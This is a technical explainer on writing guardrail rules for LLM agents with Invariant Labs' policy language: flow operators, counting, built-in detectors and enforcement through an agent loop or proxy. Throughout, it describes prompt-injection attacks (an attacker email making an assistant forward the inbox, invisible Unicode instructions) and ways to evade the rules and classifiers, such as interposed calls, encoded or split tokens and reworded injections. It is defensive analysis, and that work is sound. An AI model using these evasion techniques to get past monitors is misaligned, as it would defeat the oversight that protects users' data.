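Prohibitions are also easy to combine. If two teams put their rules into one file, the result forbids whatever either team forbade, regardless of the order of the rules. Permissions are less predictable because one team's broad permission can allow what another team meant to block, and a language with both permissions and prohibitions needs a way to resolve conflicts. However, a language with only prohibitions has no rule that can grant an exception. To let the assistant email the company's outside accountant, the developer has to edit every rule that would block the message.

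The main argument for denying by default is that it makes mistakes visible. If a prohibition contains a misspelled tool name or an argument that doesn't exist, it will probably never match, and the harmful action goes ahead without an error. The same mistake in a permission blocks a harmless action, and a user complains. Such mistakes are easy to make with Invariant Labs' own examples. The send_email tool has an argument called "recipient" in the tutorial, but it is "to" in the rule-writing reference. A developer who copies a rule from the reference into the tutorial's agent therefore tests a field that the call doesn't have.

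Invariant Labs advises developers to keep watching their agents and to add rules as they find new behaviour. This works for nuisances that do little harm the first time, such as an agent stuck in a loop, but less well against data theft, because an attacker may need to succeed only once. For an assistant with two or three tools, an approved list takes one rule and little upkeep, so there is a good case for including it alongside the prohibitions.

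### The cost of trying every combination

Because the author of a rule leaves the search to the program, a short rule can create a lot of work. A rule with k event variables has up to n^k bindings in a trace with n events of the right type. Invariant Labs' *Advanced Guardrails* has a rule with three such variables, which reports an error when the agent calls check_status three times. In a trace of 200 tool calls, there are 8 million ways to fill the three variables. The calls must come in order, which leaves one arrangement of every three different calls:

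200 × 199 × 198 / 6 = 1,313,400

A fourth ordered variable would bring the number to 64,684,950.

An engine can avoid most of this work by checking the tool's name before it combines events. If only five of the 200 calls are to check_status, 10 triples remain. If all 200 are, the check eliminates none, and the rule is meant to find agents that repeat the same call in this way. In live use, the rule would report an error at the third call, before the triples multiplied, so the problem mainly affects people who scan recorded traces.

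In Invariant Labs' 2024 sample code, the agent's loop passes the whole list of messages to the monitor on every round. An engine that started from scratch after each call would examine 65,998,350 triples over a run of 200 calls, about 50 times as many as the finished trace contains. An incremental engine examines only the triples that include the newest call, which comes to 19,701 for the 200th call and 1,313,400 over the whole run.

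Invariant Labs says the 2025 engine is incremental. It keeps state between checks, caches results and works out the matching parts of a rule in advance, so little remains to check when the model's response arrives. It also checks inputs while the model is responding, which the company claims can often remove the delay from those checks. Checks on the response still add some delay, because they can't finish before the response exists.

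Caching probably matters most for detectors, since running a classifier takes far longer than comparing two names. Suppose a trace contains 100 tool calls, each followed by its output, and a rule applies an injection classifier to any output that precedes another call. Running the classifier separately for every pair of an output and a later call would take 4,950 runs, while caching the results would reduce that to at most 100. Invariant Labs writes that its engine schedules these model runs automatically. Running the classifier in advance can waste some runs, however, because the engine may classify a web page and the agent may then never send an email.

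Invariant Labs gave no measurements to support these claims. It called the hosted service "low-latency" in its rule-writing reference, but it did not give a time in milliseconds, a trace length or a number of rules there, in the Gateway guide or in the April 2025 announcement.

Open Policy Agent's *High Performance Policy Decisions* gives a budget of about one millisecond for authorising a request between small network services. It also identifies a part of Rego, the "linear fragment", that can meet such a budget even as policies grow. In this fragment each variable has at most one possible value, so the program never has to search. An Invariant rule that ranges over the events of a trace does not fit that description. Agents can usually tolerate a longer wait, since a model's response often takes a second or more. But developers with long traces should time their rules, especially those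 with three or more event variables or a detector call.

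## Rules about order, data flow and repetition

### The two operators

Most rules about more than one event use the flow operator, `->`. Invariant Labs' *Dataflow Rules*, a chapter of the documentation, defines it as a flow between two events with any number of steps in between. The direct-succession operator, `~>`, stands for a flow of length one, with no other message between the two events. Suppose the email assistant produces this trace:

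| No. | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | Message: the user asks for a reply to Bob |
| 2 | Message: the assistant says it will check the inbox |
| 3 | ToolCall: get_inbox |
| 4 | ToolOutput: the inbox |
| 5 | Message: the assistant says it will reply |
| 6 | ToolCall: send_email |

Under these definitions, `->` holds between each event and every later one, which makes 15 pairs, while `~>` holds only for the five pairs of neighbouring events, such as events 3 and 4.

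The assistant message that carries the call comes between events 1 and 3, so they are not adjacent. A rule that uses `~>` to catch a tool call straight after a user's message would probably never match an ordinary trace. It could still match some of the sample traces in the documentation, which list a tool call without the surrounding message, so a developer who tests on those samples may get a misleading result.

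Despite its name, the flow operator appears to test only order. In 2024 Invariant Labs advertised an engine "based on information flow analysis", which suggests that the program follows data from one event to the next. But Invariant Labs' *Loop Detection*, another chapter of the documentation, uses the same arrow to link repeated calls to a tool named check_status. In the sample trace these calls have no arguments or outputs, so the rule should match even though there is no data to follow. The company's 2024 blog post also describes the condition as one event occurring after another. In a later package description, a rule with the arrow has the error message "Don't use send_email after get_website", which likewise mentions only order.

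The 2024 README is wrong, or at least misleading, when it says that the arrow requires "two consecutive tool calls". One of the rules in *Loop Detection* looks for a call to check_status with at least two others after it. If the arrow linked only consecutive calls, each call would have at most one successor and the rule could never match. An attacker could also evade a rule by having the agent make a harmless call between reading the inbox and sending the email.

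### Why order stands in for influence

Each time a language model chooses an action, it normally receives the whole trace so far. Any part of that text may affect the choice, and software outside the model can't reliably tell which part did.

Checking for copied text doesn't solve this, because an injected instruction can cause a call that contains none of its words. If an attacker's email tells the assistant to delete the newest draft, the resulting call contains the draft's ID and nothing from the email. A rule based on order would catch this call, which a test for copying would miss. The rule uses order as a cautious substitute for influence, treating everything the model has already read as a possible cause of the next call.

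The substitute works best when the first event in the rule is a tool output. A model can request several tools in one message, and if it requests get_inbox and send_email together, it has written the email before seeing the inbox. A rule that starts from the get_inbox call, like the one in the 2024 README, may still match because that call comes first in the list, though the documentation doesn't explain how the program orders calls within a message. A rule that starts from the output of get_inbox avoids this problem, since the output arrives after both calls.

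### What caution costs the email assistant

In its tutorial, Invariant Labs combines the arrow with the injection detector, prompt_injection. With the variables renamed and the message shortened, the rule is:

```
from invariant.detectors import prompt_injection

raise "email after a suspicious message" if:
    (inbox: ToolOutput) -> (send: ToolCall)
    inbox is tool:get_inbox
    send is tool:send_email
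    prompt_injection(inbox.content)
```

Suppose the assistant reads the inbox at nine and finds one suspicious email. At ten the user asks it to tell Anna that lunch has moved, and at eleven to send Bob some meeting minutes. Neither request is related to that email, but the rule reports both because the inbox output stays in the trace and precedes every later call. Neither the user nor the agent can clear the condition during that run.

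If the suspicious email is still in the inbox, starting a new run helps only until the assistant reads the inbox again. Anyone who knows the user's address can therefore stop the assistant from sending mail by sending an email that looks like an attack, even if the model doesn't obey it.

The detector's mistakes last just as long. If it wrongly flags one harmless email in a hundred, and the assistant opens 50 harmless emails one at a time, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%, assuming the mistakes are independent. After a false alarm, a version of the rule for single emails stops the assistant from sending anything for the rest of the run.

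Developers can reduce the cost by narrowing the second event:

- In another version of the email rule, Invariant Labs forbids only messages to addresses outside the company, so the assistant can still write to Bob.
- For the Slack attack, Invariant Labs forbids a message after the agent has read a spreadsheet only if the argument link_preview is true. The agent can send the same summary with previews turned off. However, the rule misses a call that omits the argument and relies on a default of true.
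- For coding agents, a rule in the 2024 README forbids running code that imports Python's os module, which gives access to files and other parts of the operating system, after the agent has fetched a web page. Other code can run.

A condition that narrows a rule has to select the right cases. The 2024 blog post contains a rule meant to stop an agent that has visited an untrusted website from running code that uses pickle, a Python format that can execute commands when a program loads a file. But the rule's address pattern starts with trusted.com, so it covers only visits to the trusted site.

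The software around the agent can also respond to an error without refusing the action outright. Invariant Labs suggested in 2024 that it could return the error to the agent or ask a person for confirmation. Confirming the email to Anna takes the user a few seconds, but a user who has to confirm every email for the rest of the day may stop reading them.

If the data has a recognisable form, a rule can test for copying as well as order. This one looks for a GitHub access token that the agent has read in a file and put into an email:

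```
raise "GitHub token from a file sent by email" if:
    (read: ToolOutput) -> (send: ToolCall)
    read is tool:read_file
    send is tool:send_email
    (token: str) in find("ghp_[A-Za-z0-9]+", read.content)
    token in send.function.arguments.body
```

The documentation takes the broader approach, with a rule that forbids the agent to open a pull request or add a comment once any message has contained a secret key. In the accompanying trace, the user pastes in a token and the agent opens a pull request whose text, as printed, doesn't include it. The rule above would allow an email that similarly left out the token. But it would also miss a token that the agent had encoded or split between two emails, and an attacker can ask the agent to do either.

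### Data that leaves the trace

Order is cautious only about events in the trace. As with the copied payroll file, a rule misses data that the agent saves in one run and sends in another:

| Run | Tool calls in order | Does a rule on get_inbox -> send_email match? |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | get_inbox, save_note | no, because there is no email |
| Tuesday | read_note, send_email | no, because there is no inbox |

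The same gap exists when a second agent with its own trace sends the email, or when the software shortens a long run by replacing old messages with a summary. A developer can add read_note to the list of private sources, but the rule then reports every email sent after the assistant reads any note, even a shopping list.

Systems for information-flow control attach labels to the data itself. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), data derived from both trusted and untrusted sources counts as untrusted, and one policy lets a tool send data out only if every recipient may read it. If the note store kept these labels, Tuesday's email would still carry the restrictions on Monday's inbox. Labels alone don't remove the false alarms, because by default anything a model writes takes on the combined labels of everything it received, so the email to Anna would count as untrusted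 too. False alarms become less common when untrusted tool results are kept in variables, which the agent can handle without showing their contents to the model. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) rejects a ban on public writes after any private read as too restrictive, and an Invariant flow rule imposes something close to that ban. The paper's own method is less restrictive but gives a weaker guarantee. It blocks direct flows of data, but someone who can watch the sequence of tool calls may still learn a little from the agent's decisions. For a small assistant with one private source, an order rule is much easier to add, because the developer doesn't have to change how the agent stores or passes data.

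### Chains of events

A rule about three events uses the arrow twice, on separate lines. This is the documentation's example with the variables renamed:

```
raise "user asked to send, and the result mentions Peter" if:
    (ask: Message) -> (send: ToolCall)
    send -> (result: ToolOutput)
    ask.role == "user"
    "send" in ask.content
    send is tool:send_email
    "Peter" in result.content
```

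Invariant Labs presents this as a way to prevent a flow, but the email has already been sent by the time its result exists. At that point, the program can still stop the result from reaching the model or stop the agent's next step. To prevent an action, a rule must match before the action happens, so the chain should end with the tool call.

The second arrow also accepts any later output, whether or not it came from send_email. If the assistant sends an email to Anna and then reads an inbox that mentions Peter, the rule matches. The documentation recommends `~>` for pairing a call with its own output, which works as long as the agent makes one call at a time. Suppose it makes two in one message:

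| No. | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | ToolCall: send_email |
| 2 | ToolCall: get_inbox |
| 3 | ToolOutput: result of send_email |
| 4 | ToolOutput: result of get_inbox |

Here `~>` pairs the get_inbox call with the result of send_email and misses the result of get_inbox because event 3 comes in between. Adding the condition `result is tool:send_email` is more reliable because the program then uses the identifier that links an output to its call.

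Two arrows can also lead to the same event. A developer might want to stop outgoing email only when the agent has both read a private file and visited a website, in either order:

```
raise "email after a private file and a website" if:
    (page: ToolOutput) -> (send: ToolCall)
    (file: ToolOutput)
    file -> send
    page is tool:read_website
    file is tool:read_file
    send is tool:send_email
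```

This rule would allow an agent that had only read files to send email. The published examples always declare a new variable to the right of the arrow, so developers should test the third line of the body before relying on it.

### Counting repeated calls

The arrow can express a fixed number of repetitions, as in the rule with three variables for three calls to check_status. For larger or variable numbers, the language has a quantifier called count. It takes a block of conditions and a minimum, a maximum or both. Here is a rule adapted from Invariant Labs that stops an agent from requesting too many virtual machines:

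```
from invariant import count

raise "too many machines" if:
    count(min=3):
        (request: ToolCall)
        request is tool:allocate_virtual_machine
```

The rule matches once the trace contains three calls to the tool, anywhere in the trace. In the sample trace, the agent requests one virtual machine and then two more in a single message. If the software checks that message before running its calls, as in the 2024 monitoring example, it stops with only one machine allocated. The rule counts requests, so failed attempts also count toward the limit.

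*Loop Detection* describes a retry loop as an agent repeating a call without any change in its input or output. The rules in the chapter test only the tool's name, which is enough for check_status because it has no arguments. For a tool such as get_email, the same rule would report an agent that opened three different emails. The developer has to add the comparison:

```
from invariant import count

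raise "opened the same email three times" if:
    (first: ToolCall)
    first is tool:get_email
    count(min=2):
        first -> (again: ToolCall)
        again is tool:get_email
        again.function.arguments.id == first.function.arguments.id
```

This still doesn't require the calls to be close together, so it matches both a stuck agent and one that opens an email in the morning, at noon and in the evening.

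Loops that alternate between two tools are harder to count because `count`, as documented, counts assignments of events to variables. If a block declared one variable for reading a file and another for a later edit, the sequence read, edit, read, edit would contain three assignments, because the first read precedes both edits. A rule with a minimum of three would therefore trigger after two rounds. Counting only the edits is simpler, and all the published examples declare one variable per block.

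### A maximum that doesn't limit

The documentation's main example of count has both a minimum and a maximum. With new variable names and a shorter message, it reads:

```
from invariant import count

raise "repeated status checks" if:
    (start: ToolCall)
    start is tool:check_status
    count(min=2, max=10):
        start -> (repeat: ToolCall)
        repeat is tool:check_status
```

Invariant Labs writes that this rule doesn't trigger if there are more than ten calls. This conflicts with the definition on the same page, which requires between two and ten different assignments for the variable `repeat`. The rule can still trigger with more than ten calls, because `start` can be any call to `check_status`, not just the first, and only one choice of `start` has to meet the definition.

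With 12 calls, the first has 11 others after it, which exceeds the maximum. The second has ten and satisfies the rule, and so does every call up to the tenth, which has two. That makes nine valid choices for start:

| Calls to check_status | Valid choices for start | Match by the definition? | Match by the written claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | no | no |
| 3 | call 1 | yes | yes |
| 10 | calls 1 to 8 | yes | yes |
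| 11 | calls 1 to 9 | yes | no |
| 12 | calls 2 to 10 | yes | no |
| 50 | calls 40 to 48 | yes | no |

By the definition, the rule therefore matches any trace with three or more calls, so the maximum does not affect whether it raises an error. Running the rule on a trace of 12 calls would show whether the program follows the definition or the claim.

The discrepancy does little harm in live use, because the rule reports an error at the third call. It matters more to someone who searches recorded traces for short loops and gets the long ones as well. To make the maximum count, the developer can leave out the variable start and put the whole condition inside the block:

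```
from invariant import count

raise "between 3 and 11 status checks" if:
    count(min=3, max=11):
        (call: ToolCall)
        call is tool:check_status
```

There is now one total for the trace, and a twelfth call takes it over the maximum. A maximum is odd in a prohibition because the agent can make the error disappear by repeating the call more often. A developer who wants to stop long loops should leave out the maximum.

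### Time and running totals

None of the documented event types has a time field, so a developer can't use them to write rules such as "no more than five emails an hour" or "no payment within ten minutes of a password change". The count quantifier can limit emails per trace, but a trace may last two minutes or a whole day, and the limit starts again with each new run. The surrounding software could count recent emails and pass the number to the rule as a parameter, but that software would then have to handle most of the timing and counting.

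Running totals cause a similar problem, because `count` counts events but doesn't sum the values inside them. Suppose an agent may spend 1,000 euros in one run. A rule that tests each payment separately allows three payments of 400 euros. A rule that adds up to three payments together would catch this case but not 11 payments of 100 euros, and no fixed number of variables covers every combination.

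A cautious version is possible with two rules:

```
from invariant import count

raise "payment above 250 euros" if:
    (pay: ToolCall)
    pay is tool:make_payment
    pay.function.arguments.amount > 250

raise "more than four payments" if:
    count(min=5):
        (pay: ToolCall)
        pay is tool:make_payment
```

Together the rules allow at most four payments of up to 250 euros each, which keeps the total at or below 1,000 euros, provided that every amount is in euros. They also block a single payment of 300 euros or a fifth payment of 10 euros, even if the total would stay within 1,000 euros. If that is too strict, it is better to put the limit in the payment tool, which can keep an exact balance across all runs.

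### Obligations

Some policies require the agent to do something, such as log every email it sends or close an account it opened for a test. An Invariant rule can't fully express "B must follow A" because it matches patterns of events in the trace, and B may still happen as long as the run continues.

A stricter policy is partly expressible. If the agent must log an email in its very next tool call, a rule can look for a different call in that position:

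```
raise "email not logged at once" if:
    (send: ToolCall) ~> (result: ToolOutput)
    result ~> (msg: Message)
    msg ~> (following: ToolCall)
    send is tool:send_email
    following.function.name != "log_email"
```

This assumes that the agent makes one call at a time and that the program treats a message and the call inside it as adjacent. Even then, an agent that sends an email and stops never makes the wrong call, so the rule has nothing to match.

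Requirements about what must come first are easier to enforce, given a suitable language. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system whose language includes the predicates Before, After, Forall and Exists. In one example, a shop's agent may look up an order only if it has already identified the customer by email. The customer lookup must have succeeded, the order must exist, and it must belong to that customer. Agent-C can check the last two conditions by querying the state of the shop's tools, but an Invariant rule can check them only if the information is in the trace or the surrounding software supplies it.

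Before a tool call runs, Agent-C checks whether adding it to the trace would break the policy. If it would, Agent-C has the model generate a different call, such as one that identifies the customer first. Agent-C can therefore enforce the "no email without asking" policy, which is awkward to write in Invariant's language.

Checking each proposed call can't guarantee that an agent will do something later, because the agent may stop first. The software that runs the agent can detect when a run has ended, so it can check the finished trace with a few lines of ordinary Python and write any missing log entries itself.

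## The built-in detectors

Conditions on tool names, recipients and order describe what an agent does. To check what a text contains, such as a card number or a planted instruction, a rule calls a detector. Invariant Labs documents about a dozen of these functions, which work in very different ways:

| Function | Method | Result | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| pii | Presidio, a library for finding personal data | list of findings | types of data; all by default |
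| secrets | not stated, probably text patterns | list of types, such as GITHUB_TOKEN | none |
| copyright | not stated | list of licences, such as MIT_LICENSE | a threshold, in one example only |
| unicode | the Unicode category of each character | list of categories | categories; all by default |
| python_code | a Python parser | imports, built-in functions, function calls, syntax errors | IPython mode |
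| semgrep | Semgrep, a tool that searches code for risky patterns | list of issues with severities | programming language |
| prompt_injection | an unnamed classifier | true or false | a threshold, in one example only |
| moderated | a classifier from Koala AI or OpenAI | true or false | threshold of 0.5, adjustable by category |
| is_similar | probably embeddings | true or false | three named levels or a number |
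| ocr | Tesseract, a text recognition program | text found in an image | optional configuration |
| llm | GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini | the model's answer | prompt, temperature, maximum length |
| llm_confirm | GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini | true or false | the same as llm |

The documentation gives no error rates for any of them.

### Personal data

In 2024, Invariant Labs said it based its checks for personal data on Presidio, an open-source library from Microsoft. Presidio uses patterns for data with a fixed form and a statistical model for names and places. Card numbers are easier to detect because their last digit is a check digit, calculated from the others. The number in the company's sample trace, 378282246310005, passes this test, and changing any one digit would make it fail. Names have no check digit, so the model has to use the surrounding words to determine whether "Lily" is a client or a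 flower.

By default, pii looks for every type of personal data it knows, which is too broad for an email assistant. One sample rule from Invariant Labs forbids email to outside addresses once any tool output has contained personal data. Nearly every inbox contains names and email addresses, so for this assistant the rule amounts to a ban on outside email after reading the inbox. It is more precise to look for card numbers in the outgoing email:

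```
from invariant.detectors import pii

raise "card number in an outside email" if:
    (send: ToolCall)
    send is tool:send_email({ to: "^(?!.*@ourcompany.com$).*$" })
    any(pii(send.function.arguments.body, ["CREDIT_CARD"]))
```

In the sample trace, the agent reads meeting notes that contain the card number and then emails a summary to an outside address. The summary mentions the client but not the card. The company's rule reports that email, while the narrower rule allows it and would probably also allow an email in which the agent had written the number out in words.

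In its April 2025 announcement, Invariant Labs overstated what its rule does. It wrote that the rule "ensures that no PII is leaked to an external email address" (PII is personally identifiable information), but the rule uses the faulty address pattern and doesn't call the pii detector.

### Secrets and licences

The secrets function returns the types of credential it finds in a text. Invariant Labs lists four: GitHub tokens, AWS access keys, Azure storage keys and Slack tokens. If that list is complete, the function doesn't detect private encryption keys or database passwords. An ordinary password such as "blue-Tuesday" has no recognisable form, so a developer has to protect it by restricting what the agent may do after opening the file that contains it. Because the function returns only a token's type, a rule that compares a token in a file with the text of an email has to extract the token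 with find, as in the earlier GitHub example.

The copyright function appears to recognise only licence text. Invariant Labs' *Copyrighted Content* describes the function as detecting "if any licenses are present" and lists only licence names as results. Its only sample is one line of code under a comment containing the title of the GNU General Public License. Nothing suggests that the function compares text with a collection of protected works, so a chapter copied from a novel would pass, as would a source file without its licence header.

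This makes the function a poor test of infringement. The MIT licence, for example, lets anyone reuse code if they keep the copyright notice and the licence text. Invariant's sample rule flags an agent that keeps them but misses one that breaks the licence by deleting them. The function is more useful to a company that wants to keep code under particular licences out of its product, since a rule can test for "GNU_AGPL_V3" and ignore MIT.

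### Hidden characters

The Unicode text standard sorts characters into categories, such as lowercase letters (Ll) and private-use characters (Co), and the `unicode` function returns the categories it finds. This helps detect instructions that attackers hide in characters that a screen doesn't display but a model can still read. The rule has to name the categories to look for, because the function looks for all of them by default, so `any(unicode(msg))` would match every message that contains a letter.

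Invariant Labs' *Jailbreaks and Prompt Injections* has a rule that looks for characters in Unicode category Co (private use), but the rule matches the accompanying sample attack only because of a notation mistake. The sample gives the hidden characters as \uE013A, \uE0165 and so on. In JSON, \u takes exactly four digits, so a program reads the first as the private-use character E013 followed by a visible "A". The five-digit codes, which the author evidently intended, are variation selectors, invisible characters that normally choose between forms of a symbol. In a known scheme for encoding text with variation selectors, they spell "Just say hi." Variation selectors belong to category Mn (nonspacing marks), so the rule would miss a correctly written version of the attack.

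Adding Mn to the rule would catch the attack but also report many harmless emails, because the category includes some accents and the selector that often follows a heart emoji. It is more precise to search for the characters themselves:

```
raise "hidden characters in a tool output" if:
    (out: ToolOutput)
    not empty(find(r"[\U000E0000-\U000E01EF]", out.content))
```

This range covers most variation selectors and the Unicode tags, another set of invisible characters that attackers use. It still causes a few false alarms because the emoji flags of England, Scotland and Wales contain tags.

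### Code

According to Invariant Labs' *Code Validation*, the python_code function parses a program without running it and lists the modules it imports, the built-in functions it uses and the names of the functions it calls. The earlier rule against running code that imports os relies on the list of modules. That list should be accurate for ordinary import statements, but it can miss a module whose name the program works out while running. The rule also does not block subprocess, another module that can run system commands. Allowing only approved modules would solve the subprocess problem but not the problem of names worked out at run time, so the code still needs an isolated environment.

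The python_code function only parses text that is entirely Python, which causes problems in two of the company's samples. One rule forbids eval, a function that executes text as code, and applies python_code to every message. The rule works on the sample message, which contains only "eval(untrusted_string)". If the agent had written "Here is the code:" above that line, the message would not be valid Python, and the parser would probably report a syntax error without listing any calls. The check works better on the argument of the tool that runs the code.

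The other sample rule reports syntax errors in such an argument. Its trace contains a harmless print command that starts with a space. Python rejects an indented first line, but IPython, an interactive version of Python, removes the space and runs the command, so developers whose agents use IPython should set ipython_mode to true.

The semgrep function passes code to Semgrep, which covers other languages and patterns that a list of names can't capture. Invariant Labs demonstrates it on a Python program that runs whatever the user types as a system command, and on a Bash command that downloads a script and executes it immediately. Both sample rules report issues of any severity. The company says Semgrep can also find deprecated functions, so these rules could stop an agent for using outdated but harmless code. Checking the severity field would avoid this.

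Neither function follows code from one tool call to the next. If the agent saves a script with one tool and runs it with another, the second call may contain only `bash setup.sh`.

### Injections and harmful content

Invariant Labs doesn't name the classifier behind prompt_injection. The earlier sample with a threshold of 0.7 implies the classifier produces a score, but the documented function has no threshold parameter and returns only true or false.

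A widely used classifier of the same kind gives some idea of the error rates to expect. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* reports that, on datasets not used for training, the classifier caught 99.74% of injections, 91.59% of its alarms were correct, and its overall accuracy was 95.25%. These figures imply that about 5,044 of every 10,000 prompts were injections. The classifier missed about 13 of them and raised about 462 false alarms on the 4,956 harmless prompts, a false-positive rate of 9.3%.

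A second test of the same classifier gave a very different result. astoreyai's *NSPL DeBERTa Prompt Injection Detector v1*, which presents a retrained version, reports that the original caught only 22 of 60 injections (36.7%) and raised no false alarms on 56 harmless prompts. The retrained version caught 49 of the 60 with one false alarm, though its training data came from the same collection as the test prompts. A developer can't assume that either set of figures applies to the emails and web pages an agent reads.

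Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text, and sometimes no threshold separates the two. In the five-row test by Balunović and colleagues, the attack's score for "safe" implies an injection score of about 0.41, far below that of the harmless row, so any threshold low enough to catch the attack would also have flagged the harmless row. An attacker who can try many wordings can usually find one that a classifier passes.

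The moderated function detects hate speech, harassment, explicit content and similar material. It does little to prevent data theft, since a polite request to forward the inbox contains none of these. Invariant Labs' *Moderated and Toxic Content* lists two classifiers to choose from and a default threshold of 0.5. Developers can set a different threshold for a single category, and one sample rule lowers it to 0.15 for threatening hate speech. The sample names this setting cat_thresholds, but the function's definition uses cat_threshold, so developers may need to check that their setting takes effect.

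One of the two classifiers, Koala AI's *Text-Moderation*, is a downloadable English-language model that may perform worse on other languages. The other is OpenAI's moderation service, which requires sending the text to OpenAI, and OpenAI can change the model behind it. Mozilla.ai notes in *OpenAI moderation guardrail*, a documentation page for a different guardrail library, that developers can specify a dated version of the model for reproducible results. Invariant Labs documents no such setting for the `moderated` detector.

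### Images, similarity and language models

The injection detector, prompt_injection, takes text, so a rule has to extract the words from a screenshot before it can check them. The ocr function does this with Tesseract, and the rule can then pass the result to the detector. Errors in the two steps compound, so if Tesseract correctly read 90% of the planted instructions and the detector caught 80% of those, the rule would catch 72%.

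The is_similar function tests whether a text resembles a target such as "cats". It probably converts both into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measures how close they are. Developers can choose between the levels "might_resemble", "same_topic" and "very_similar", but Invariant Labs doesn't give the numerical threshold for each. Developers therefore have to test whether, for example, an email about a vet's bill counts as resembling "cats".

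A rule can call a language model to check conditions that are harder to define. Invariant Labs' *LLM-as-Guardrail* includes a rule that checks whether a message requests elevated privileges, even indirectly. The `llm` function returns the model's answer as text, while `llm_confirm` returns true or false. Invariant Labs warns that these calls are slow and suggests `is_similar` where speed matters. The calls also send the text to OpenAI, even if the developer evaluates the rules locally with `LocalPolicy`.

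The same page has an injection check that prompts the model to answer only YES or NO and then tests whether the answer equals "YES". If the model outputs "Yes" or "YES.", the rule treats the text as harmless. llm_confirm avoids this comparison, though the model can still misclassify the text.

### Are the rules deterministic?

Invariant Labs calls its rules deterministic, which means that the same input always gives the same result. The matching meets this definition, because the same trace and the same detector results should always produce the same bindings. The detectors meet it to different degrees:

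| Condition | Same result for the same text? | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| tool names, order, counts, regular expressions | yes | the rule's author |
| unicode, python_code | yes | the rule's author, or code that hides what it loads |
| secrets, copyright, semgrep | probably, until an update | forms or patterns the function doesn't know |
| pii, prompt_injection, is_similar, moderated with Koala AI | normally, while the model stays the same | the model's judgement |
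| moderated with OpenAI | normally, until OpenAI changes the model | the model's judgement |
| llm, llm_confirm | not necessarily | the model's judgement and random variation |

The random variation in the last row comes from the temperature, which controls how much chance affects a language model's choice of words and is set to 0.2 by default here. The same borderline message could therefore pass a check once and fail it the next time.

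A deterministic classifier that misjudges an email will misjudge the same email every time. This consistency makes the rule easier to test and debug, but it doesn't prevent the mistake. Invariant Labs' distinction between strict and fuzzy rules is more helpful. A rule is fuzzy if any of its conditions depends on a model's judgement.

### How false alarms accumulate

The earlier estimate of about 39% assumed 50 harmless emails, a false-positive rate of 1% and independent errors. The same calculation gives the chance of at least one false alarm per run for other rates and other numbers of harmless tool outputs:

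| False-positive rate | 10 outputs | 50 outputs | 200 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 18.1% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 86.6% |
| 9.3%, as implied by Protect AI's figures | 62% | 99% | over 99.9% |

One false positive can block many actions, because the flow operator considers all earlier emails as well as the latest. Suppose the assistant opens 50 harmless emails and sends a reply after each, with a 1% false-positive rate. A rule that considered only the latest email would wrongly block an average of 0.5 replies per run. With the flow operator, the average is 10.9, or 22% of all replies. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a run below 5%, the classifier would need a false-positive rate of about 0.1%.

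Real errors are correlated. If a phrase in one customer's signature triggers the classifier, the classifier will probably flag every email from that customer. At the same average error rate, this clustering leaves more runs without a false alarm, but the affected customer may never get a reply. A developer can measure this by running the rule over recorded traces from ordinary use before letting it block anything.

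### Combining detectors with strict rules

Invariant Labs warns that classifier-based injection detection "is only a heuristic" and can never be completely accurate. It advises developers to use the classifier only as a first line of defence and to add data-flow rules and precise restrictions on tool calls. This is better guidance than its claim on the front page of the product documentation that the product "blocks prompt injections".

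Adding the detector to a rule as an extra condition can only reduce the number of actions the rule blocks. Suppose 100 injected emails each cause the assistant to write to an outsider. A correct rule against all outside email after the assistant reads the inbox would stop all 100. If the rule also required the classifier to detect the injection, it would stop about 37, given the 36.7% detection rate in the smaller test. The company's sample rule on the page with the warning uses the classifier as an extra condition.

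The extra condition does reduce false alarms, so it makes sense for actions that are too common to forbid outright. The most harmful actions need a rule without it, such as this one, which can run alongside the earlier rule against any email after a suspicious message:

```
raise "outside email after reading the inbox" if:
    (inbox: ToolOutput) -> (send: ToolCall)
    inbox is tool:get_inbox
    send is tool:send_email({ to: "^(?!.*@ourcompany.com$).*$" })
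```

If the classifier misses an attack, the assistant may still send a colleague a misleading email, but the strict rule stops it from emailing the inbox to the attacker, as long as send_email accepts only one recipient at a time. The rule also stops the assistant from answering customers after reading their mail. A company that needs these replies could have a person confirm each outside email.

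## Enforcing rules in running agents and on Model Context Protocol traffic

In the earlier example, the assistant read an inbox containing an attacker's message and then requested an email to backup.desk@yahoo.com, which broke the rule against writing outside the company. The rule can prevent that email only if it runs after the model requests the email and before the tool sends it.

### Checking a stored trace

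In offline analysis, the developer saves the trace, loads the rules and calls `policy.analyze(messages)` after the run ends. The result shows the violation, but by then the attacker already has the email. In 2024, Invariant Labs presented offline analysis as the simplest way to use the analyzer and to learn how an agent behaves.

### Checking inside the agent's loop

The 2024 analyzer also had a class named Monitor, which developers could call from the code that runs the agent. In outline, the loop looks like this:

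```
while True:
    response = ask_model(messages)
    messages.append(response)
    monitor.check(messages)
    messages.extend(run_tools(response))
    monitor.check(messages)
```

When the response contains the email to the Yahoo address, the first check raises an exception, an error that interrupts the program. The program never reaches the line that runs the tools, so the email is not sent. The check covers the whole response, so if the model had requested emails to Bob and to the Yahoo address together, the exception would have blocked both.

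The developer decides what happens next. Invariant Labs suggested removing the call or ending the session. Code that catches the exception and continues should also delete the offending call from the message list, or the next check may find it again. The company previewed handlers that would repair violations automatically, but marked them as experimental and not ready for use.

The second check, which is optional, inspects tool outputs before the model receives them. Without it, a program enforcing a rule against passwords in files reports a password only after the next model response, when the model's provider has already received the file.

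For agents built with the LangChain framework, a ready-made component called MonitoringAgentExecutor added the checks. In either case, someone had to edit the agent's code.

### Checking in Gateway

Gateway, the proxy, removes that requirement. The request for the Yahoo email takes this path:

1. The agent sends the conversation so far to Gateway instead of the provider.
2. Gateway applies the rules to it, finds no violation and forwards it.
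3. The provider returns a response that contains the call to send_email.
4. Gateway applies the rules again, finds the match and returns an HTTP error to the agent in place of the response.

The agent's software never receives the call, so the call can't run. According to Invariant Labs, the error includes the violated rule, its message and the position of the offending text in the conversation. The software still needs code to handle the error. If it sends the same request again, the model may produce the same call, and Gateway will block it again.

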